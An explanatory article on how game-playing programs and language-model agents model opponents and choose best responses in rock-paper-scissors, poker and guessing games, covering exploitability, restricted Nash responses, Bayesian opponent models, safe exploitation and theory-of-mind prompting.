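# How language-model agents model an opponent's strategy in competitive games and choose a best response

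## Best response, equilibrium and the risk of exploiting an opponent

Opponent modelling means building a representation of how another player chooses moves, to predict the next move and prepare a reply. Game theorists and programmers have worked on it for decades, mostly in games where players hide their cards or intentions, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for this task. An *LLM agent* is a program that lets such a model read the state of a game and choose the actions.

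Exploiting an opponent is attractive because most opponents make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* (Borghetti, 2008) gives the example of a player who realises that an opponent always throws rock, and so can win every round by throwing paper. But a player who always throws paper is predictable too, and an opponent who notices can start throwing scissors. How far to go in punishing a mistake is an old problem in game theory, where it has a precise formulation.

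### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a complete rule for playing a game: for every situation a player can face, it assigns a probability to each legal action. "Always paper" is a strategy, and so is "each throw one third of the time". The *expected payoff* u(σ, τ) is what a player using strategy σ wins per round, on average over many rounds, from an opponent using strategy τ. A *best response* to τ is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against it:

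BR(τ) = argmax over σ of u(σ, τ)

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, playing an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least a fixed amount v on average, called the *value* of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to throw each option a third of the time, and v is 0.

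That guarantee is less useful than it sounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against every opponent, however weak. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, ran a round-robin among the 25 entrants of a rock-paper-scissors programming competition, and the program that played at random came 20th. No program beat it by much, but it beat none of them, while the better programs gained points against the weak ones. In poker, equilibrium play does profit from some mistakes, but it does not adapt to exploit them.

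*Exploitation* means departing from equilibrium play to win more from an opponent's predictable errors. Its price is *exploitability*, which is how far below v a strategy falls against the opponent that counters it best:

ex(σ) = v − (the lowest u(σ, τ) over all τ)

Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. Almost everything else has some.

### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

If an opponent throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the best response is to always throw paper. Paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Always throwing rock would average 0, the same as equilibrium play, and always throwing scissors would average −0.25.

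If the opponent switches to scissors, always throwing paper loses 1 a round, four times the average gain of 0.25 if the opponent doesn't switch. If q is the probability that the opponent has already switched, the expected payoff per round is 0.25(1 − q) − q. This is positive only when q is below 0.2, so always throwing paper is worthwhile only if the player is more than 80% sure that the opponent hasn't switched.

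The obvious compromise is to throw paper with probability p and otherwise play the equilibrium mix. Payoffs combine in proportion, so this earns 0.25p from the rock-heavy opponent and risks losing p to one who switches. Gain and risk shrink together, and the exchange rate never improves. A more careful hedge does improve it:

| Strategy | Payoff against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
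| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise equilibrium | +0.125 | −0.50 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | +0.167 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the third row gains more than the half-and-half mixture and risks less, because its rock beats the scissors that would beat its paper. Accepting the first 0.33 of risk adds 0.167 of gain, while accepting all the remaining risk adds only another 0.083.

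Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling's *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* gives a general method for finding such hedges, called the *restricted Nash response*. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the modelled strategy with probability p, which represents confidence in the model, and may do anything the rest of the time. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is the rock-and-paper mix in the table when p is between two thirds and eight ninths, equilibrium play when p is lower, and always paper when p is higher.

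### Two poker games and the programs that play them

Much of the research on LLM agents uses poker, an *imperfect-information game*, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters. Two versions recur.

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) describes Leduc Hold'em, a game designed to keep the strategic elements of poker while being small enough to calculate. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting with bets of 2 chips, one public card is dealt, and a second round follows with bets of 4. Each round allows one bet and one raise. A private card that pairs the public card wins; otherwise, the higher card wins.

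Limit Texas Hold'em uses the full 52-card deck. Two forced bets, the small and big blind, start the hand. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt in stages of three, one and one. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass when there is no bet to match), call (match a bet) or raise by a fixed amount, which doubles for the last two betting rounds. Each round allows at most four raises, and the best five-card hand takes the pot.

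A computer can calculate an exact best response in Leduc hold'em in a fraction of a second because the game is small. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, so researchers usually have to merge similar hands before they can calculate a best response.

LLM agents often face, or borrow advice from, a handful of older programs:

- Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) plays against itself over and over, tallies how much more each untried action would have earned at each decision, and shifts probability towards the actions it regrets not taking. In two-player zero-sum games its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.
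- MCCFR, the Monte Carlo version, examines only a random sample of the game on each pass.
- DeepCFR replaces the table of regrets with neural networks that estimate them.
- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the long-run payoff of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- DMC (deep Monte Carlo) plays hands to the end and trains a network on the payoffs that followed each action.

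DQN and DMC are not guaranteed to play an equilibrium strategy, but they can still play strategically. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), both DQN and CFR learned to bluff without being instructed to, and CFR won only slightly more often than DQN.

The name of a program's algorithm also doesn't tell us how well the program plays. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained their MCCFR player for Leduc until its exploitability fell below 0.01 chips a hand, which is equilibrium play for practical purposes. But the player labelled "CFR" in the limit Hold'em experiments of Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Rationality with Bi-Directional Deliberation Reasoning*, lost an average of 1.49 chips a hand across six opponents, more than a player choosing at random did (0.87), and it lost 3.88 a hand to DeepCFR. Zhang and colleagues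 also dealt strong hands more often than a fair deck would, so even a perfect strategy for the ordinary game would have been slightly unsuited to theirs. Still, beating their CFR player is poor evidence that an agent can beat an equilibrium player.

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player against losing on average, because two opponents' combined play can hurt that player even by accident. This applies to *Agent-Pro* (2024), which tested its agent in four-player limit Hold'em against DQN, DMC and the language model GPT-3.5.

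### What exploitation costs in poker

Johanson and colleagues measured how badly a best response to one opponent can do against others. They recorded millions of hands by each of seven limit Hold'em programs, modeled each program from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a response to each model. They then played every response against every program. The response to A60, a very weak program left over from a failed experiment, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it (a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size), while an approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93. Against each of the other six programs and the equilibrium player, the same response lost between 305 and 701 millibets a hand, compared with 750 for folding every hand.

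A best response does very well against its target but very badly against nearly every other opponent. Hedging helps even more in Leduc poker than in rock-paper-scissors. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested restricted responses there against an opponent who called far too often. With p at 0.5, the restricted response achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. They also compared restricted responses with a coin-flip method that plays a full best response half the time and equilibrium otherwise. The two methods won similar amounts across the main set of opponents, but the most exploitable strategy the coin-flip method used could lose 2.04 chips a hand, compared with about 0.15 for the restricted response.

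Hedging helps less when the opponent is already good. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) found that a response's exploitability was usually less than a tenth of its gain, but could exceed the gain when the opponent was close to optimal. Similarly, of the full best responses Li and Huang plotted, the most exploitable was the one aimed at the mildest opponent, even though there was little to win against it.

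All of this assumes a *fixed* opponent, who keeps one strategy. An *adaptive* opponent changes strategy in response to play, sometimes deliberately. McCracken and Bowling point out that anyone who knows how a modeller reacts to past moves can calculate its next move and beat it. Reasoning step by step about the other side's reasoning is called level-k reasoning. Li and Huang tested agents in Leduc against an opponent that first played badly to lure the agent into exploiting it, then countered the agent perfectly. An agent with no limit on its own exploitability lost 1.25 chips a hand, while the same system with a limit of 0.15 chips lost 0.009.

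### Measuring how much of a weakness an agent exploits

Raw results are hard to compare between opponents, because some opponents have much more to give away. A better measure is the *share of the available gain*:

share = (payoff − equilibrium payoff) / (best-response payoff − equilibrium payoff)

All three payoffs are measured against the same opponent. Equilibrium play has a share of 0, a perfect counter has a share of 1, and an agent that misreads its opponent can have a negative share. In the rock-paper-scissors example, throwing paper with probability p gives a share of p, and the rock-and-paper hedge gives two thirds.

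Dividing an agent's winnings by what a best response would have won makes results against different opponents easier to compare. In *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), a neural network trained to adapt to opponents in Leduc won 0.220 big blinds a hand from a wild, frequently raising opponent and 0.117 from a very passive one. These were roughly a third and two fifths of the best-response winnings, so the agent did about equally well against both, even though it won almost twice as much from the first. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it lost 0.165 a hand where equilibrium play broke even, a share of around −0.75. In *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), average winnings in the tiny game of Kuhn poker seemed to show no improvement against unfamiliar opponents. Dividing the agent's winnings from each opponent by the best-response maximum showed that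 it had improved, but against opponents from whom even a best response could win little, so the average had barely changed.

Win rate is an even worse measure because it ignores the size of the pots. An agent can win most hands by taking many small pots while losing the few large ones. Chen and colleagues had eleven agents play Leduc against six styles of opponent. ReTA, an LLM agent that plans several moves ahead, had the highest win rate, 58.1%, but earned 0.383 chips a game, while MCCFR won 50.8% of its games and earned 0.914 chips a game.

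The MCCFR result also shows why the formula subtracts the equilibrium payoff. MCCFR does not adapt to its opponent, so none of its 0.914 chips came from opponent modeling. An LLM agent that earns a similar amount from weak opponents may simply be playing sound poker.

Calculating the share requires an exact best response, and therefore an opponent whose strategy the experimenter can write down. This is feasible for scripted players in Leduc, but much harder in full Hold'em or against another language model. When an exact best response isn't available, the most informative substitute is to run the same agent without its opponent model and measure how much worse it does.

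Luck adds noise to all of these measures. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 10 millibets a hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. LLM agents typically play a few hundred hands, since every decision requires a call to the model. Many experimenters therefore deal each hand twice with the players' cards swapped, which cancels much, but not all, of the luck of the deal.

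### From observed moves to a reply

An agent that models its opponent must describe the opponents it might face, infer which of them it is facing, and use that inference to choose a move.

A description of an opponent can be detailed or coarse. Southey and colleagues start from a probability distribution over complete strategies, each of which specifies what the opponent would do with every hand in every situation. Chen and colleagues use a short list of *play styles*, such as the "nit", who folds too much, and the "maniac", who raises with almost any hand. A short list is quicker to learn from, but an opponent may fit none of its styles.

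The agent has to infer the opponent's strategy from little evidence. Even in rock-paper-scissors, where every throw is visible, throwing rock half the time differs from throwing it a third of the time by only about two standard errors after 32 rounds. Poker reveals less, because a player who folds does not show their cards, so the agent never learns whether the fold was timid or sensible. A principled way to combine this evidence is Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probability of each candidate strategy according to how well it predicted the moves. The resulting probabilities are the agent's *belief* about the opponent.

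Choosing a move is a separate skill from modelling the opponent. An agent may correctly label an opponent as a nit (an overly cautious player) and then fail to bluff more, even though the label calls for it. It may also bluff more for an unrelated reason and profit without having inferred anything. Judged by final chip count, the first agent would look mediocre and the second perceptive, so a claim about opponent modelling needs separate evidence for the agent's inference and its choice of move.

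A language model does all this through text. Zhang and colleagues use two prompts for limit Hold'em. In the first, they tell the model that it is a Texas Hold'em player, summarise the rules and ask it to win as many chips as possible. The second, sent at each decision, lists the public cards, the model's own hand, the chips each side has put in, the opponent's latest actions and the legal moves. The model replies in words, and a program converts the reply into a game action.

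The language model is the *backbone model*, and the prompts, memory, search and other code around it form the *scaffold*. The backbone retains nothing between calls unless someone retrains it. Any information about the current opponent must therefore be in the prompt, whether as a log of past hands, a table of probabilities over play styles, or a note that the player folds too often.

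## Bayesian opponent models in poker

Southey and colleagues worked out how to apply Bayesian updating to poker, even when a fold leaves the opponent's cards hidden. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two candidate strategies.

### An example with two types of opponent

Suppose an opponent is either "tight" or "loose". Both types always bet a strong hand. With a weak hand, the tight type bets 10% of the time and the loose type 40%. Strong and weak hands are equally common. The player has no information about which type it faces, so it assigns each type a *prior* (the probability before any evidence) of 50%.

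When the opponent bets, a player who calls wins 6 chips if the opponent's hand is weak and loses 2 if it is strong. If q is the probability that the hand is weak, calling earns 6q − 2(1 − q) chips on average, which is positive only when q is above 25%. Under the prior, the opponent bets a weak hand 25% of the time on average. For every 100 bets with strong hands there are 25 with weak ones, so q is 25/125, or 20%, and the player should fold.

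Now suppose the player has already seen the opponent hold four weak hands and bet three of them. The *likelihood* of that record, meaning its probability under each type, is 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the tight type and 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.0384 for the loose type. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence:

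P(loose) = (0.5 × 0.0384) / (0.5 × 0.0384 + 0.5 × 0.0009) = 0.977

The average rate of betting weak hands is now 39%, so q is about 28%. Calling earns about 0.26 chips on average, so the player should call. Calling becomes better than folding when P(loose) passes 7/9, or about 78%.

Some observations count for much more than others. The table gives the probability of each outcome of a hand, and the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the opponent is loose:

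| What the player sees | If tight | If loose | Effect on the odds of "loose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet, then a weak hand shown | 0.05 | 0.20 | × 4 |
| A bet, then a strong hand shown | 0.50 | 0.50 | × 1 |
| A bet, cards never shown | 0.55 | 0.70 | × 1.27 |
| No bet | 0.45 | 0.30 | × 0.67 |

A revealed strong hand is not evidence for either type, because both types bet every strong hand. If the player folds to a bet, the opponent's cards stay hidden. The bet could have been a bluff or a strong hand, so its likelihood is the sum of the first two rows. About six such bets shift the odds as much as one exposed bluff, so a player who keeps folding learns slowly.

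The LLM agent SAGE applies the same rule to a short list of play styles. Southey and colleagues applied it to complete strategies.

### Inference over complete strategies

For a strategy τ and a record of past hands, the rule is:

P(τ | hands) ∝ P(τ) × P(hand 1 | τ) × P(hand 2 | τ) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the probabilities still need to be rescaled to sum to 1. If a hand ends with both players showing their cards, P(hand | τ) is proportional to the product of the probabilities that τ assigns to the opponent's actions, given the opponent's cards. The probabilities of the deal and of the player's own actions can be left out because they don't depend on τ. If either player folds, the method sums this product over every set of cards the opponent could have held.

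Southey and colleagues' approach assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same throughout and doesn't depend on the player's strategy. They call both assumptions unrealistic.

A Bayesian opponent model also needs a prior. For Leduc, Southey and colleagues gave each decision situation an independent Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, centred here on folding, calling and raising a third of the time each. If all the cards were visible, this prior would have the same effect as having already seen the opponent take each action twice. If the opponent then raised three times out of four in some situation, the estimated probability of raising there would be (2 + 3)/(6 + 4), or 50%, rather than 75%.

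Independent priors fail in Texas Hold'em because a player almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so what the player learns from one situation has to carry over to others. Southey and colleagues therefore had a poker expert define a family of strategies with ten adjustable numbers. Five describe the opponent's play: how strong a hand must be to open the betting or to raise a bet, how often the opponent bluffs and folds relative to optimal play, and how often they play a strong hand slowly as a trap. The other five describe how the opponent expects the player to behave.

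### Three ways to respond

Southey and colleagues tried three ways of turning the posterior into a strategy for the next hand. The *Bayesian best response* maximises the expected payoff over the whole posterior. It works backwards through the tree of possible hands, averaging over what the opponent might do and taking the best action at each of the player's own decisions. The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) response picks the most probable opponent strategy and plays a best response to it. *Thompson's response* draws an opponent strategy at random from the posterior and plays a best response to it.

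The three responses can disagree. Suppose the player in the two-type example has seen one weak hand bet and one weak hand checked, so P(loose) is 0.73. Averaged over both types, the chance that a bettor is weak is 24.1%, just below the threshold for calling, so the Bayesian best response folds. The MAP response treats the opponent as certainly loose and calls, losing about 0.07 chips per call on average. Thompson's response calls in 73% of hands.

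The extra calls are useful because they reveal the opponent's cards, but the Bayesian best response maximises only the next hand's payoff and gives no value to information that might help later. Southey and colleagues expected Thompson's response to explore more reliably than MAP, which can keep playing one counter-strategy and never reveal how the opponent plays in other situations.

Exact calculation was too slow for real play, so for each match Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 strategies from the prior and treated them as the only candidates. Updating after a hand then meant adjusting 1,000 weights.

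### Results over 200 hands

Each match lasted 200 hands, roughly as many as a program might get to play against a human. Southey and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 matches for each pairing in Leduc and 280 in Texas Hold'em. They compared the Bayesian players with an equilibrium strategy and with Vexbot, a program that models opponents from observed frequencies without a prior.

In Leduc, all three Bayesian players clearly outperformed Vexbot and won similar amounts against new opponents drawn from the prior. The MAP and Thompson players reached a steady winning rate within ten hands, while the Bayesian best response took longer. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test possible, because the prior described the population of opponents exactly.

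Vexbot did slightly worse than the Bayesian players against the equilibrium player, which nobody can beat on average. Because it had no prior, Vexbot could form estimates that no real strategy could produce, such as that its opponent always has the winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the estimate.

In fewer than 20 hands, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies usually held nearly all the probability, which is why the three responses played so similarly. This rapid convergence is partly a product of the sampling. Leduc has 936 distinct decision situations, by Caen and colleagues' count, so 1,000 random strategies cover very little of the range of possible strategies. A high posterior shows that a strategy is the best of the 1,000 samples, but doesn't measure how close it is to the opponent's real strategy.

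In Texas Hold'em, Southey and colleagues tried only Thompson's response, which did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. They suggest that 200 hands may be too few to identify a good model in such a large game, even with the expert's prior.

### Using equilibrium play as the prior

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, avoided the need for an expert. Their program assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy until the evidence indicates otherwise. For each point in the betting, it estimates the frequency of an action as:

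(N × equilibrium frequency + times observed) / (N + all observations at that point)

They set N to 5, so the prior counts as much as five observations. If equilibrium play raises 50% of the time and the opponent has raised 3 times in 10 observations, the estimate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or 37%. After 30 raises in 100 observations, it is 31%.

The program can't work out from a raising frequency alone which hands the opponent raises with, so it assumes a sensible pattern. If the opponent raises 30% of the time where an equilibrium strategy would raise 50%, the program removes the weakest hands from the equilibrium raising range until the modelled opponent also raises 30% of the time. This is deliberately cautious because it keeps the modelled opponent close to good play. The program then computes a best response to the model.

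In limit Texas Hold'em, Ganzfried and Sandholm's program played a fixed near-equilibrium strategy, GS5, for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then rebuilt its model of the opponent every 50 hands. The table compares its winnings over the whole match, in millibets per hand, with those of GS5 alone. The last three opponents listed had finished near the bottom of computer poker competitions.

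| Opponent | GS5 alone | With the opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 854 | 1,769 |
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
| Always calls | 582 | 930 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

This is good evidence that the gain came from modelling the opponent, because both programs played the same strategy for the first third of the match, and the modelling program then had to use a coarser version of the game than GS5 did. The smallest improvement, against a player who always folds, is more impressive than it looks, because nobody can win more than 750 millibets a hand from such a player, and the modelling program won about that much after the first 1,000 hands.

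However, the winning rate against GUS2 and the player who always raises fell for several hundred hands after modelling began. GS5 had rarely entered long sequences of raises in the first 1,000 hands, so the program had little data on them and relied on the equilibrium prior. In hand 1,006, it held a very weak hand and kept raising on the last betting round because an equilibrium player would have folded weak hands there, but the actual opponent never folded. An equilibrium prior is therefore most misleading in the situations that equilibrium play avoids, and a best response can lead the program into them.

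Playing more hands fixes this problem but doesn't correct a wrong guess about which cards the opponent bets with, because the program counts actions and ignores cards shown at the end of a hand. It can't distinguish an opponent who raises a random 30% of hands from one who raises the best 30%, however long they play. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) showed that existing modelling methods can fail to converge on an opponent's true strategy, and proposed one that does.

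### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

All these methods finish by playing a best response, which can lose heavily if the opponent model is wrong. Two standard methods limit this risk.

The restricted Nash response of Johanson and colleagues assumes that the opponent follows the model only with probability p. This assumption adds only a hidden coin flip at the start of each hand, so an ordinary equilibrium solver can compute the response. They proved that for any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model.

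The posterior probability that an opponent is loose should not be used directly as p, because p must also allow for opponents who are neither loose nor tight. In the two-type example, suppose the pot held 4 chips before the bet of 2, and the player's hand beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. In equilibrium, the opponent bets a third of weak hands and the player calls two thirds of bets. Compared with this equilibrium strategy, always calling earns 0.07 chips a hand more against the loose type and 0.33 less against an opponent who never bluffs. The restricted response to the loose type therefore calls every bet only if p is above 5/6. The posterior of 0.977 is above that threshold, but it doesn't account for an opponent who bluffed three times to attract calls and will never bluff again.

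Johanson and colleagues tested the method on the same seven Hold'em programs they had used for plain best responses, choosing p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. Against the very weak program A60, the restricted response won 582 millibets a hand, compared with 2,170 for the plain response and about a sixth of 582 for equilibrium play. Averaged over all eight opponents, including A60, the same restricted response won 78 millibets a hand, while the plain one lost 142. The averages for the restricted responses ranged from 43 to 78, so not all of them beat the equilibrium player's average of 56.

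Small errors in the model also reduced winnings less when the responses were restricted. S1239 and S1399 are nearly identical programs. The plain response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand from S1239, while the plain response to S1239 won 106. The restricted versions won 105 and 111, respectively.

A program can also choose from a prepared set of such responses instead of inferring the opponent's strategy during play. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four counter-strategies and an algorithm that favours whichever has been winning the most. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs, the version with restricted responses won more than equilibrium play did, while the one with plain best responses did poorly. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to games with several opponents by giving each opponent a separate probability of following the model.

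The other approach is *safe exploitation*, which *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes as trying to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm argued in 2011 that this was impossible. A player's $50 lead could be pure luck against an equilibrium opponent, and gambling it away would then leave the player below the value of the game on average.

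Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, avoided the objection by counting the opponent's mistakes instead of the player's winnings. Whenever the opponent makes a mistake, the player adds the amount that mistake gives away on average to an allowance that starts at zero. In each hand, the player chooses the best response to the model among strategies whose exploitability is within the allowance. If the opponent is setting a trap, the player loses at most what the opponent has already given up.

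The guarantee limits exploitation because some weaknesses never add to the allowance. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even against every throw, so the allowance stays at zero and the player can never start exploiting even an opponent who always throws rock. The same is true of excess bluffing in the poker example. Against a player who calls two thirds of bets, a bluff wins 4 chips a third of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, so it breaks even, and the loose type gives nothing away by bluffing too much. By contrast, an opponent who never bets strong hands misses calls worth an average of two thirds of a chip per hand, and each such hand would add enough to the allowance to cover two hands of always calling.

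Safe exploitation also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, because without one there is no guaranteed value to protect. Only approximate equilibria are available for large games, so Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy. This guarantee is weaker but still usable. In small games, a program can check the risk directly. Li and Huang build restricted responses from observed frequencies, then calculate each one's exact exploitability in the original game before playing it.

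### Scarce data and changing opponents

Limiting risk doesn't make the opponent model more accurate. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to model one program, though 1 million gave reasonable results. They also recorded the private cards in every hand, including those that ended in a fold, when a real opponent would never see the cards. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) adapted the restricted response to smaller samples by relying more on the model in situations with more observations.

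Old data can also be worse than none. Suppose the opponent in the example, whom the player now believes to be loose with probability 0.977, becomes tight. Each weak hand that the opponent checks multiplies the odds of "loose" by only two thirds. The player needs to see seven such checks in a row before it goes back to folding, and until then each call loses 1.27 chips on average. The more evidence the player has gathered that the opponent is loose, the longer this correction takes. A common remedy is to give older hands less weight, which helps the model adapt faster but leaves it with even less data.

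### Trained networks in place of a written prior

Some recent systems train a neural network to choose a reply from a record of the opponent's behaviour, without a hand-written prior or the use of Bayes' rule during play. Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, OMIS, in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*. They trained a best response to each of ten opponents and recorded the games. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on these records to predict the best response's next move, the opponent's next move and the eventual payoff.

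Jing and colleagues proved that such a network's moves follow the same distribution as posterior sampling, the method behind Thompson's response. The proof assumes the network fits its training data perfectly and that the situations in the data don't depend on the opponent. The training opponents in effect become the prior. The network treats an unfamiliar opponent as whichever training opponent behaves most similarly, so it still can't represent a kind of play absent from its training data.

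During play, OMIS also simulates several steps ahead for each legal move, using its predictions of what the opponent will do. It follows the search result only when the estimated payoff passes a threshold. Jing and colleagues tested OMIS in a chase, a foraging game and a cooking game, all without hidden information, against opponents who changed policy every 20 episodes. OMIS earned more on average than all the rival methods.

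Much of OMIS's performance came from its search, since it did a lot worse without it. A rival search method with a fixed, scripted opponent model helped less and sometimes made play worse. This suggests that predicting the actual opponent mattered, although the two methods also searched differently. In the chase, OMIS correctly predicted only 60% of familiar opponents' moves and 46% of unfamiliar opponents' moves.

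StratFormer, the network that Caen and colleagues trained for Leduc, does handle hidden cards. Its inputs include running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, both overall and in situations such as facing a raise. In the first phase of training, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy while the network learns to predict the opponent. In the second, the network learns to copy the best response to very exploitable training opponents. For opponents closer to equilibrium, Caen and colleagues mix in the equilibrium strategy with a weight of up to 35%. The weight serves a similar purpose to p in a restricted response, but it provides no worst-case guarantee.

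StratFormer won more than equilibrium play did against 8 of 12 test opponents, with an average improvement of 0.106 big blinds a hand across all 12. One wildly aggressive opponent accounts for most of that improvement, and without it the average is about 0.04. Against the equilibrium strategy itself, StratFormer did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play. The test opponents were new, but Caen and colleagues generated them in the same way as the 50 training opponents, which made the test favourable, much like drawing opponents from the prior.

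Learning to predict the opponent helped. When Caen and colleagues gave prediction less weight in the second phase, the average improvement fell to 0.061, although they measured this in a shorter test. But prediction didn't prevent the losses to the opponent who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds, even though the opponent's folding rate was one of its inputs.

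## Prompting a model to reason about what the opponent thinks

Bayesian programs and trained networks predict an opponent from a record of its moves. People often predict each other by considering what the other person wants and believes, an ability known as *theory of mind*. In a card game, a *first-order* belief is about the opponent's cards or next move, such as "she probably has a king". A *second-order* belief concerns what the opponent believes about the player, such as "she thinks I have a king". Bluffing relies on second-order beliefs, because a bluff works only if the opponent takes the bet as a sign of a strong hand.

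In 2023, researchers began prompting game-playing language models to reason about what their opponents think. Such a prompt might help a model understand its opponent, or it might just make the model reason for longer before it moves.

### Levels of reasoning in a guessing game

In "guess 0.8 of the average", each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 0.8 times the group's average wins. A *level-0* player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, which gives an average of about 50. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and picks 0.8 × 50 = 40. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 40 and picks 0.8 × 40 = 32. A level-k player picks 50 × 0.8ᵏ, which approaches the equilibrium at the bottom of the range as k grows.

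Reasoning further ahead is not always better. The table shows what happens to a fifth player, whose own guess also moves the average:

| Fifth player's guess | Against four players on 50 | Against three players on 50 and one on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (level 1) | Wins (target 38.4) | Ties with the other 40 (target 36.8) |
| 32 (level 2) | Wins (target 37.1) | Wins (target 35.5) |
| 26 (level 3) | Wins (target 36.2) | Loses to the 40 (target 34.6) |
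| 20 (level 4) | Loses to the 50s (target 35.2) | Loses to the 40 (target 33.6) |

Against four players who all choose 50, any whole number from 21 to 49 wins, so winning doesn't prove that a player judged the others' level correctly. In a mixed group, a smaller overestimate of that level is enough to lose.

Real groups are mixed, and Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, built this into their theory. Their step-k player expects a mixture of players who think fewer steps, instead of assuming that everyone is exactly one step behind. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

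f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

A step-k player knows the relative frequencies of players at lower steps but ignores players at step k or above. If τ is 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their guesses would average 44, so the step-2 player picks 35. A step-3 player picks 33 and a step-4 player picks 32, so further steps make little difference.

Most experiments with people use two thirds instead of 0.8. The equilibrium guess is then 0, but Camerer and colleagues report that group averages are typically between 20 and 35. Their median estimate of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, was 1.61 across 24 such data sets, and a value of about 1.5 fitted many other games too. A player who reasons all the way to equilibrium will therefore usually lose to ordinary people.

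### Beliefs about beliefs

Level-k reasoning describes a single choice, but a poker player has to revise beliefs throughout a hand. The standard model for one agent is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent can't see the true state, so it gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after every observation and picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff.

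Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to several agents with the *interactive POMDP*. Each agent's belief now covers the world and the other agents, including their abilities, preferences, intended actions and own beliefs. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) writes the set of things that a level-l agent i must assign probabilities to as:

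ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

S is the set of states of the world, and Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the other agent, j, one level down. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the world, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP.

Suppose a poker opponent holds a jack, queen or king and plays either tight or loose. An agent that ignores the opponent's beliefs needs six probabilities, one for each combination of card and style. If it also allows for ten different views the opponent might have of the agent's own card, it needs 60, and after each bet it has to work out how the opponent would have revised each view. Each further level of beliefs about beliefs multiplies the work again.

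Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the computation by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level. This cut the number of beliefs to consider but not the number of possible plans. Adding agents makes the problem harder. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the best general method at the time could handle five agents.

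*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) trained a neural network to predict other agents instead of specifying nested beliefs by hand. The network's weights capture what the training agents have in common, which serves as a prior. After observing a new agent, the network forms a summary of that agent, which serves as a posterior. The network also learned that agents can hold false beliefs, and it could predict those beliefs when trained to do so.

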